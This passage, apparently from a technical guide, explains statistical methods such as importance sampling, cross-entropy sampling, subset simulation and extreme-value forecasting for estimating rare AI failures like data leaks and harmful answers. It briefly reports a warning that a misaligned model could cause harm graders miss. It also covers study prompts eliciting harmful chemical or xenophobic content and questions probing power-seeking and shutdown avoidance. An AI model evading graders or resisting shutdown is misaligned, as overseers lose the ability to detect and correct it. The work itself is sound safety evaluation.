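Such mistakes are common even in well-known tests. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. When they compared the full set with the corrected one, nearly all the agents had better safety scores on the corrected set, because some of their apparent violations had come from errors in the test.

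After removing questions that people found too hard, Kelly and colleagues audited the remaining 251 question families and dropped 115, for reasons including ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, and variants that changed the task. They then had a second model review the answers that their automatic grader had marked wrong. It flagged about 3% of those answers as possibly right, which is about 0.3% of all runs.

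An error of that size hardly affects a comparison between models that score 97% and 91%, but it is 30 times the failure rate that a 99.99% claim allows. The review also covered only answers marked wrong, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted, which in a safety test are the missed failures.

### Failures the grader can't see

A grader can judge only the record it receives. The customer-service agent might write a harmless reply but attach the wrong person's invoice, or send a confirmation email to somebody else's address. A grader that reads only the chat would pass both conversations. Williams and colleagues' graders labeled only the model's final reply in each conversation. That suits a forecast of how often replies go wrong, but it can miss harm an agent does in earlier steps.

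Some failures also leave little trace in what a model writes. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that a grader doesn't detect. A model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal failures that don't show in its actions, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

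Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on the scoring rule, because the rule determines which events count as failures. The company should therefore say in its claim what the grader examined. It can also expand the record the grader examines to include every account lookup, email and attachment, and then plant leaks in each to check that the grader finds them.

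## Test failure-prone cases more often and correct for it

Most cases in a representative test produce no failures. Failure-seeking tests find failures much faster, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests show where and how a model fails, not how probable those failures are. *Importance sampling* combines the two kinds of test. The tester runs failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then weights each failure to correct for the oversampling.

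Testing failure-prone cases more often can greatly reduce the number of tests needed when failures are very rare. According to *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, a handbook chapter, measuring a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% takes 10 billion direct samples.

### How the weights work

Suppose 0.1% of the customer-service agent's conversations are about an order that someone else in the household placed, and the agent leaks data in 9% of them. In every other conversation, the chance of a leak is 1 in 100,000. The overall leak rate is then

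0.1% × 9% + 99.9% × 0.001% ≈ 0.01%,

or 1 in 10,000, right at the limit of the company's claim.

In a test of 2,000 ordinary conversations, the company would expect only two of these household requests and would have an 82% chance of seeing no leaks. If it tested 1,000 household requests and 1,000 other conversations instead, it would see about 90 leaks among the household requests and almost certainly none among the others. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives an estimate of 0.1% × 9% + 99.9% × 0 = 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000, which is close to the true rate.

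The same correction works for any choice of test cases. If a case x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, each failure on it gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x).

The estimate from N tests is

(1 ÷ N) × Σ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ), summed from i = 1 to N,

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed. In the example, household requests make up half the test but 0.1% of real use, so each leak among them counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002 of a leak. Ninety such leaks in 2,000 tests again give 0.009%.

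The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure rate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the short proof. If f(x) is the probability that case x fails, a single test contributes on average

Σ q(x) × (p(x) ÷ q(x)) × f(x) = Σ p(x)f(x).

The q's cancel, leaving the failure rate in real use. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every case that can occur in use and fail. If the test never includes some kind of failing case, the estimate will be too low on average, however many tests the company runs.

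An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a particular test. A leak among the 1,000 other conversations has a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.5, or about 2, which is a thousand times the weight of a household leak. The company has about a 1% chance of seeing one, which would raise its estimate from 0.009% to 0.109%, eleven times the true rate. Over many repetitions, these rare overestimates balance the slight underestimates in most tests.

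The weights also have to be right. If household requests really make up 0.2% of conversations, the leak rate is about 1.9 in 10,000, more than double the estimate. The company can measure this share by counting household requests in its logs, without running the agent or looking for leaks. A count over 100,000 logged conversations would give the share to within about 20%.

### The ideal test and why nobody can run it

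If every case either always failed or always passed, the best test would consist only of failing cases, in the proportions in which they occur in use. In symbols, the ideal distribution is

q*(x) = p(x)F(x) ÷ μ,

where μ is the true failure rate. Every test would then fail, and every failure would have a weight of exactly μ, so a single test would give the right answer.

To build this test, the company would need to know every case that fails and how often those cases occur. It could then calculate the failure rate without testing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls the ideal distribution inaccessible for this reason, so testers can only approximate it.

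The approximation needs to find many failures and cover them evenly. Suppose the agent leaks data in two situations that are equally common in use, and the company tests the first 100 times as often as the second. It will see plenty of leaks, but almost all will come from the first situation. Each leak from the second will count 100 times as much as one from the first, so the estimate will depend on how many of those few leaks the tests happen to find.

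Scattered failures also limit how much this method can reduce testing. In the running example, a tenth of the leaks occur in ordinary conversations with nothing to distinguish them, and the company can only find those by running ordinary conversations. However it divides its tests between the two groups, it can't reduce the number it needs by more than a factor of about ten. To measure the overall leak rate with a standard error of 10%, it would need about 119,000 conversations, 8% of them household requests, compared with a million under direct sampling.

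### The cross-entropy method

A company often doesn't know in advance which requests cause leaks. With the *cross-entropy method*, it can learn this from the tests themselves. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn describe the method in their handbook chapter as adaptive importance sampling. Cross-entropy measures how poorly one probability distribution matches another, and testers use the method to look for the distribution of test cases that best matches the ideal one.

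The version that Kim and colleagues used to measure rare errors in arithmetic works as follows, with the customer-service agent as the example:

1. Describe each test case by a few features, such as the kind of request, the number of customers at the address and the length of the conversation.
2. Draw a batch of cases in their ordinary proportions, run them and collect the failures.
3. For each feature, calculate what share of the failures has each value. For example, 70% of leaks might involve an address with two customers. Weight each failure by p ÷ q, so that choices made in earlier rounds don't distort the shares.
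4. Move the sampling probabilities part of the way toward these shares. If a batch contains no failures, leave them as they are.
5. Draw the next batch with the new probabilities and repeat.
6. Mix some ordinary cases back in, and use the result to estimate the failure rate.

Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds, each time moving the search a tenth of the way toward the pattern of failures in that batch. Small steps keep a few chance failures in an early batch from dominating the search. If the same pattern appears in every batch, ten steps cover about 65% of the distance to it.

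The last step is a safeguard called *defensive sampling*, which draws a share λ of the tests from the ordinary distribution. Without it, the learned distribution might make some kind of request 1,000 times rarer in the test than in real use, and a single leak on such a request would count as 1,000. Defensive sampling keeps q(x) at or above λp(x), so no weight can exceed 1 ÷ λ. With 10% ordinary cases, the largest possible weight is 10. Kim and colleagues tried 10%, 30% and 50% and found that the choice usually made little difference to the savings.

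This version adjusts the frequency of each feature separately. If leaks occurred only when two customers shared both a surname and a street, the method would make shared surnames and shared streets each more common, which would also make the combination more common. But if the agent had two unrelated weaknesses, the test would also include many cases that combine features from both but cause no failure.

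### Rare errors in school arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested the method on nine templates for school arithmetic problems. Each template had blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of the problem. They first ran every version on three fairly small models and found that, often, most of a model's errors on a template occurred when one particular blank had one particular value.

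| Model | Problem | Value | Share of the model's errors on the template | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Sugar and water in a given ratio | 1 for the water | 86% | Converted cups into teaspoons for no reason |
| gpt-oss-20b | Blue balls as a fraction of a juggler's golf or tennis balls | 2/7 | 82% | Calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvested from a field in a year | Area of 35 | 81% | Multiplied 35 by 43 incorrectly |

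The fraction 2/7 was one of 31 that could fill its blank, so it appeared in only about 3% of the problems. A sampler that learns to use 2/7 in half of the problems will turn up far more errors.

At best, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling to get an equally narrow confidence interval. That was for Gemini on the fruit problem, where the two numbers it multiplied incorrectly appear together in only 1 of every 540 problems. With 10% ordinary cases and the largest number of votes listed for each model, the median reduction across 17 pairs of model and template was only 4.6-fold, and one pair had no reduction. These figures use the best combination of batch size and test length that the researchers tried, which a tester couldn't be sure of choosing in advance.

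The estimates were precise enough to distinguish models that ordinary scores can't. Both gpt-oss-20b and the Qwen model scored above 99.9%, but their failure rates differed by a factor of 2.4, with margins of error of only about 7% and 2% of the rates.

These results come from an unusually convenient setting, where every problem has a known answer and a short list of blanks describes everything that can vary. The researchers also treated every version as equally likely, so the failure rates apply to an even mix of problems rather than to the questions people actually ask. To use the method on the customer-service agent, the company would have to describe its conversations by their features and use its logs to estimate how common each feature is.

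The researchers counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong. Voting removes random errors and leaves the ones a model makes consistently, which are the easiest to target. On the fruit problem, the saving for Gemini was 156-fold with 16 votes, 2.8-fold with eight, and 1.06-fold with four. A customer gets a single answer from the agent, so the company should probably expect something closer to the smaller savings.

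The method also had no failures to learn from in the most reliable cases. Kim and colleagues set aside nine pairs of model and template that showed no failures in 100,000 problems. When a batch contains no failures, the sampling probabilities stay at their starting values, which is the same as direct sampling. The researchers expect that patterns might emerge with more testing, but they haven't shown this.

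### Sampling answers from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling for a different source of chance. They kept the prompt fixed and estimated its elicitation probability, here the chance of a harmful answer in one run. In place of failure-prone prompts, they used an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The weight of each harmful answer is

probability of that answer from the original model ÷ probability of it from the altered model.

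Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of those answers. Each harmful answer is weighted by 1/5,000, so the original model's estimated elicitation probability is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 runs, the altered model would produce about 250 harmful answers, while the original would probably produce none.

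Real weights vary much more. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or parts of words), so small differences build up. If the altered model is 1% more likely than the original to choose each token of one 200-token answer, and 1% less likely to choose each token of another, the two answers' weights differ by a factor of about 55. Changing the model more drastically therefore doesn't always help, because the additional harmful answers it produces may be ones the original would almost never give. Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose how far to alter the model, and blended the original model back in to limit how much the weights vary.

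Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct runs per prompt, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest at that probability, because 10,000 direct runs produce only one harmful answer on average. The researchers acknowledge that their direct estimates are unreliable for such prompts, and they left out prompts for which direct sampling found no harmful answers.

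They also tested two models for flattering the user and making up facts, using 20 harmless prompts for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

Because the method takes little compute, the researchers could measure the effect of rewording 309 harmful requests. The wording of the request about spreading xenophobia mattered on other models besides Phi-4. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. Direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings quickly produced harmful answers.

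A very low estimated failure rate for one wording of a request is weak evidence that the model is safe in use. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated failure rate was exactly zero with the original wording and 14% with a rewording. When a developer averages over the wordings people use, a few bad ones can account for most of the failure rate.

The tester needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to alter the model and calculate the probability of each answer. A developer can do this with its own model, but a company that rents a model through an online service usually can't. The experiments used single questions and models that don't reason before answering. Extending the method to conversations would require a simulated customer, whose replies would affect the result.

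### Earlier and later methods

Most of this work on language models builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which studies how to estimate the probability of an output too rare for random sampling to find. Wu and Hilton used small models. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. One group of methods used importance sampling over inputs, searching for those that produce the rare token.

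Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling probably won't work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Their example is a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a chosen output is practically impossible. If a model misbehaved only when its input had a certain hash, a search would never find an example, even though the probability of misbehavior might be easy to calculate from the size of the hash.

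Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. They instead search the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it calculates while processing a text. A rival method that also uses activations avoids zero estimates but tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Parulekar and Liu think overestimates may suit an audit for catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

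Angell and colleagues built their altered model partly from examples of unsafe answers. Yang and colleagues reduced the need for such examples by training theirs toward a related, easier target. For example, to estimate how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they might train the altered model to issue delete commands. In their simplest experiments, on events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, after accounting for training. Single estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, an old and very small model, 95% of estimates fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

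Other methods don't need a separately trained model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift their effort to unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri beat importance sampling on one small model by extrapolating from a less safe version, but their method depends on a trend that may not hold elsewhere.

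The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked, is trying to avoid sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a simple network's average output from its weights without running it. The method sometimes estimated the probability of a rare output with a relative error under 30%, even when that probability was 100 times too low for direct sampling to measure with the same computing power. This approach could eventually reveal failures that no search finds, but so far it works only on untrained networks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

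### Cruise control and drones

Engineers use the same idea for machines that move through the physical world. A car's starting speed and its distance from the car ahead are easier to describe as a probability distribution than a customer's request is. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains an approach that DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, developed with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It has three stages:

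1. **Find.** Run some simulations and fit a *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical model that predicts which starting conditions lead to failure and how uncertain each prediction is. Use it to choose new simulations near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.
2. **Target.** Draw some of the tests from the region where the surrogate predicts failures, and the rest from normal operation.
3. **Certify.** Weight the results and calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

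The last stage needs a new formula, because a weighted total is no longer a simple count of failures and the Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply. Dietrich and colleagues derived one that holds for any number of tests. For confidence 1 − β, the bound is

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. Defensive sampling matters here because without it W could be unlimited.

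In the first experiment, a car on adaptive cruise control had to brake behind another car. Collisions happened in about 0.85% of cases, all near the edge of the conditions that a simplified model had classed as safe. The new bound approached the true rate faster and more steadily than the ordinary one. The gain was smaller for a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million simulations, the new upper bound was 1.38% and the ordinary one was 1.43%, when the true rate was about 1.37%. The simplified model had also missed some of the conditions in which the drone failed.

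Neither failure rate is close to 1 in 10,000, and the formula requires many tests when failures are that rare. If half the tests are targeted and none fail, the first two terms are zero and W is 2. The company would need about 172,000 tests to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, nearly six times as many as in ordinary testing with no failures. DNV adds that any such limit depends on a realistic simulator and an accurate description of normal operation.

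### Weak spots that nobody has found

In the running example, testing 1,000 household requests and 1,000 other conversations gave an estimated leak rate of 1 in 11,000. But the other conversations make up 99.9% of real use. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 1,000 of them only shows that their leak rate is below about 0.3%, which is thirty times the company's limit of 0.01%.

Suppose the agent had a second weakness, with customers who write in two languages, that raised the leak rate in the other conversations to 1 in 5,000. The company would still have an 82% chance of seeing no leaks among those it tested. It would then report the same 1 in 11,000, although the true rate would be about 1 in 3,400.

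Common formulas for the margin of error don't reveal the problem, because they measure how much the weighted results vary, and the 1,000 clean conversations don't vary at all. The usual normal approximation, which Kim and colleagues used, would give the company a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 9,500. Kim and colleagues could check their intervals because they had already run every version of every problem, but the company can't run every possible conversation. Yang and colleagues warn of the same problem when sampling a model's answers, writing that the weights a tester observes "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

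Mixing in ordinary cases helps catch unknown weaknesses only if the test includes enough ordinary cases. If the company runs 30,000 conversations and 10% of them, or 3,000, are ordinary, an unknown weakness that causes a leak in 1 out of 10,000 ordinary conversations has a 74% chance of never showing up, assuming the targeted tests don't trigger it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the company would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations, the same number as in direct sampling, which means 300,000 conversations in total.

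Importance sampling is therefore good for measuring known weak spots but can't show that there are no others. The company could use it to compare two versions of the agent on household requests, or to check a fix. Suppose the company fixes the household problem and runs 1,000 new household requests without a leak. Since these requests are only 0.1% of real use, the company can be 97.5% confident that they cause fewer than 4 leaks per million conversations. To support the full claim, it would still need about 38,300 ordinary conversations without a leak. This is more than the usual 29,956 because the company is combining two limits, and each needs 97.5% confidence for the total to have 95%.

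## Use near-failures to estimate rarer ones

Importance sampling works best when a test produces some failures to learn from. If it produces none, the company can still learn from conversations that came close to a leak. To do so it needs a *severity measure*, a score for how close each conversation came. For the customer-service agent, the scale might have four steps:

1. The agent uses only the customer's own records.
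2. A lookup returns another customer's record.
3. The agent puts a value from that record into a draft reply.
4. The output filter misses the value, and the customer sees it.

A pass-or-fail test gives the first three steps the same score. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 conversations without a leak, but one drafted a stranger's details 50 times and the other never did. The rule of three gives both the same upper limit on the leak rate, 3 in 1,000, although only the filter kept the first agent from leaking. Near-failures are also much more common than leaks, so a fairly small test can count them.

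### A product of larger probabilities

On this scale, every leak starts as a draft, and every such draft starts with a wrong lookup. The leak rate is therefore

P(leak) = P(lookup) × P(draft | lookup) × P(leak | draft),

where the bar means "given". The formula follows from the definition of a conditional probability. Since every draft follows a wrong lookup, P(draft | lookup) is P(draft) ÷ P(lookup). In the same way, P(leak | draft) is P(leak) ÷ P(draft). Multiplying the three terms cancels everything except P(leak).

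The same rule works for any number of nested events. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) illustrates it with coin tosses. The chance of 20 heads in a row is less than 1 in a million, but it is the product of 20 probabilities of one half, each of which is easy to measure.

Suppose the agent retrieves another customer's record in 1% of conversations, drafts a reply with a value from it in 5% of those, and gets 20% of those drafts past the filter. The leak rate is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 10,000. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, the company would expect about 50 wrong lookups and would probably see no leak. But it could save each of those 50 conversations just after the wrong lookup and restart it 40 times. The 2,000 restarts would produce about 100 drafts and 20 leaks, which gives an estimate of

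(50 ÷ 5,000) × (20 ÷ 2,000) = 1 in 10,000.

If the restarts were independent, the standard error would be about 26% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 144,000 conversations to be that precise. In practice, the advantage over direct sampling would be smaller, because 40 restarts of one conversation tend to end the same way.

### How the levels work

Engineers know the steps to failure for some systems but not for others. *Subset simulation* sets the steps automatically, using any numerical severity measure. According to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016), the method was new to structural engineering when researchers proposed it there, but the idea goes back to a much older technique called splitting. A typical version works like this:

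1. Draw 1,000 cases from the usage profile, run them and score their severity.
2. Keep the 100 most severe. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold, which about 10% of ordinary cases reach.
3. Make small random changes to the kept cases and run the results, until there are 1,000 cases at or above the threshold: the 100 old ones and 900 new ones.
4. Keep the 100 most severe of these, set a higher threshold and repeat.
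5. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 cases are failures. Multiply the share of failures by 0.1 for each threshold passed on the way.

The third step uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a way to sample from a distribution by taking many small steps. Each changed case has to pass two checks. First, if the change makes the case rarer in real use, the sampler accepts it only some of the time, such as half the time if the new case is half as common. Second, the new case must reach the current threshold. If it fails either check, the sampler counts the old case again and tries another change. After enough steps, the cases appear in the same proportions as they would among severe cases in real use. Without the first check, the sampler would drift toward bizarre cases that customers rarely produce, and the result would no longer be a failure rate.

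Estimating the rate of a failure that happens once in a million uses takes five thresholds, or 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. The same number of ordinary runs would have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one failure. According to *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), the method is about 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for a probability of one in a million. But the cases within a level are related to one another, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few cases per level can make the estimate badly wrong.

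### Runaway replies in twelve models

Eshra and colleagues built RareTrap, a version of subset simulation for language models. It needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on models they rent. They measured two failures that waste computing power: runaway replies, usually defined as at least 20,000 tokens, and replies that are almost entirely repetition. They tested ten open-weight models for both failures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for runaway replies only.

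Subset simulation needs prompts that a tester can change slightly, with a known probability for each change. Ordinary text doesn't allow this, so the researchers generated each prompt from 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turned the numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small model, the *surrogate*. Changing the numbers slightly could change some of the tokens. The prompts were mostly jumbles of characters from several writing systems, with no clear request.

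For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the researchers defined a runaway reply as at least 6,000 tokens. The run had four levels:

| Level | Length reached | Share of the level's replies that reached it | Estimated share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 tokens | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1,022 tokens | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2,243 tokens | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 tokens | 23.3% | 2.33 in 10,000 |

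The final estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 0.000233. The estimate took 1,000 runs for the first level and 900 for each of the other three, or 3,700 in total. A tester would expect less than one runaway reply in 3,700 ordinary runs.

At high effort and with a 20,000-token limit, the estimate for Sonnet was 3.35 in 10,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, it was 131 in 10,000. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway replies, hidden reasoning used up all the allowed tokens, so the user got no text.

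Many of the open models' runaway replies began sensibly. The models often recognized that the prompt was unreadable, and some wrote that they should ask for clarification, but they kept generating text. One wrote "I'm confused" and said it needed to stop, then continued for about 18,000 more tokens.

Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap on four combinations of model, prompts and failure that they could also measure by direct sampling, running it five times on each. The average estimate for each combination, and most of the individual estimates, fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered, and say they have not validated much lower estimates.

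Their other results suggest that a single estimate can be off by a factor of nearly two. For Qwen3-14B, they estimated that 0.39% of replies have at least 20,000 tokens, but that 0.76% have at least 32,768. The true share can't rise with the limit, since every reply that reaches the higher limit also reaches the lower one. The estimates for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 also rose, from 0.93% at 20,000 tokens to 1.5% at 100,000.

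### How much the prompts matter

The measured rates depended heavily on the choice of surrogate, because each surrogate produces a different mix of prompts. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave runaway replies to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of those built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. This 59-fold difference is the largest in the results. Eshra and colleagues round the largest shifts up to two orders of magnitude.

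Changing the prompts can also change how two models compare. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B repeated themselves at similar rates on prompts from Qwen3-0.6B (5.7% and 5.0%), but their rates differed sevenfold on prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.61% and 0.088%). Prompt length also mattered. When it doubled from 40 tokens to 80, Qwen3-14B's estimated rate of repetition on prompts from its own vocabulary rose from 0.041% to 1.2%.

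Some of these differences may be estimation error, but most are far too large for that. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures come from controlled sets of prompts and do not estimate how often the failures happen in real use. Sonnet's rate of 2.33 in 10,000 is therefore almost useless for estimating how often paying customers get runaway replies. A tester can use such figures to compare models on the same prompts, or to check whether a fix has made a failure less frequent.

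To estimate its leak rate this way, the company with the customer-service agent would need test cases that it can alter and that still match real use. It could describe conversations by their features, as it would for the cross-entropy method, and have the sampler change one feature at a time. Varying the wording is harder, because the company has no simple way to calculate how likely a customer is to phrase a request in a particular way.

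### Extrapolate from the worst prompts

Subset simulation keeps running new tests until it reaches failures. A tester can also fit a curve to the worst results so far and extend it to rarer ones. This usually relies on *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample grows. Its central result, the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, is that for many distributions, the distribution of a sample's largest value, suitably rescaled, approaches one of only three types as the sample grows. A tester who knows the type can work from the extreme values alone, without modeling the ordinary ones.

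*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied this approach to elicitation probabilities, which can be used to rank prompts by risk even when every prompt looks safe in a single run. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, asked how bad the worst prompt would be in a set much larger than the one they tested.

They first turn each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score,

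s = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never exceed 100%.

They then assume that the largest scores follow the *Gumbel distribution*, one of the three types. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of prompts with a score above s is

S(s) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β)).

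For large s, the term e^(−(s − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−x) is almost equal to x when x is tiny. So S(s) is approximately e^(−(s − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line:

log S(s) ≈ b − cs,

where c = 1/β and b = μ/β. This also holds approximately for the tail of other distributions whose largest values tend toward a Gumbel. Jones and colleagues find b and c by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

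The worst prompt in n is, roughly, the one whose score only 1 in n prompts exceed. Setting S(s) to 1/n gives −log n = b − cs, so its score is

s = (b + log n) ÷ c,

and its elicitation probability is p = exp(−e^(−s)).

Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts. The worst prompt in 100 leaks 1 time in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 leaks 1 time in 1,000. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93. Between these two points, log S falls by log 10, or 2.303, while the score rises by 0.288, so c is 2.303 ÷ 0.288, or about 8.00. Putting the first point into the line gives b = −4.605 + 8.00 × (−2.22), or about −22.4. For the worst prompt in 100,000, log n is 11.5, so the score is (−22.4 + 11.5) ÷ 8.00, or about −1.36, which converts to a leak probability of about 2%.

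| Worst prompt in | Leak probability | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 5.18 | −1.65 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 3.89 | −1.36 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.4% | 2.91 | −1.07 |

You can check this quickly because each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, here three quarters. The worst prompt goes from four nines to three, then to 2.25 and 1.69. If the leak probability had instead kept rising tenfold at each step, it would have reached 10% for the worst prompt in 100,000 and 100% for the worst in a million.

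Small errors in the measured values cause much larger errors in the forecast. If the worst prompt in 1,000 really leaked 1 time in 2,000, the forecast for the worst in 100,000 would be about 0.6%. If it leaked 1 time in 500, the forecast would be about 6%. A twofold error either way in one measurement gives a tenfold range of forecasts. Fitting ten scores instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts are in the test.

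The forecast is also not the agent's failure rate. A prompt that makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations and leaks 2% of the time adds only 2 leaks per 10 million conversations. To forecast the chance of at least one failure in n uses, Jones and colleagues calculate

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

taking the p's for ordinary prompts from the test and those for the rare, worst prompts from the line.

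### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to get another model to explain something harmful. Running every prompt thousands of times would have cost too much, so the researchers used the tested model's word probabilities to calculate how likely it was to give one particular harmful answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

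They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the tested prompts, including the ordinary ones. Those forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

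The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning of a coming problem, but not to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

The results were better when the researchers ran each prompt repeatedly, usually 100 times, and checked the replies for a key piece of harmful information. They did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 prompts. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. The method also correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which the worst prompt in the larger set failed more than half the time but no tested prompt had. However, 100 replies are too few to measure an elicitation probability much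 below 1 in 100, so this tested only fairly common failures.

For the customer-service agent, measuring probabilities near 1 in 10,000 for each of 1,000 prompts would take at least 10 million direct runs. The company could reduce that number by dropping prompts that are clearly not among the ten worst. With access to the model's weights, it could use importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues did before making their forecast for unseen prompts.

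Jones and colleagues also tried less hostile prompts. They wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast for the worst instructions was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

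### A measure that leads toward the failure

Near-failures are useful only if cases that score as more severe are closer to failure. A company might score its agent's conversations by how annoyed the customer sounds. If leaks happen as often in friendly conversations as in angry ones, subset simulation would generate conversations with ever angrier customers without making leaks any more common.

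Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, show how much the measure of closeness to failure matters. They first estimated how often small changes to images of handwritten digits made a classifier misread them. A standard version of subset simulation gave an average rate of 9.6 per 1,000, compared with 4.0 from a million direct runs per image. The researchers attribute the overestimate to a badly set failure threshold, which counted too many cases as failures. Their method learns the measure from examples of failures and successes, and its average error was less than 0.4% of the true rate.

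Wang and colleagues then estimated how often attackers would get Llama-3.1-8B to give unsafe answers. They measured severity using the internal activations of a second model that judged the answers. A measure that had worked well on the digits had an average error of 56.6%, while the best one had an error of 2.6%. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the best measure may be less accurate than it looks. The best measure's definition of failure also differed from the judge's, so it needed a correction calculated from labeled examples. When they applied the correction from one style of attack to another, the error rose to about 42%. Recalculating the correction for the new style reduced the error to 2.9%. A company that has never seen its agent leak has no examples of its own from which to calculate this correction.

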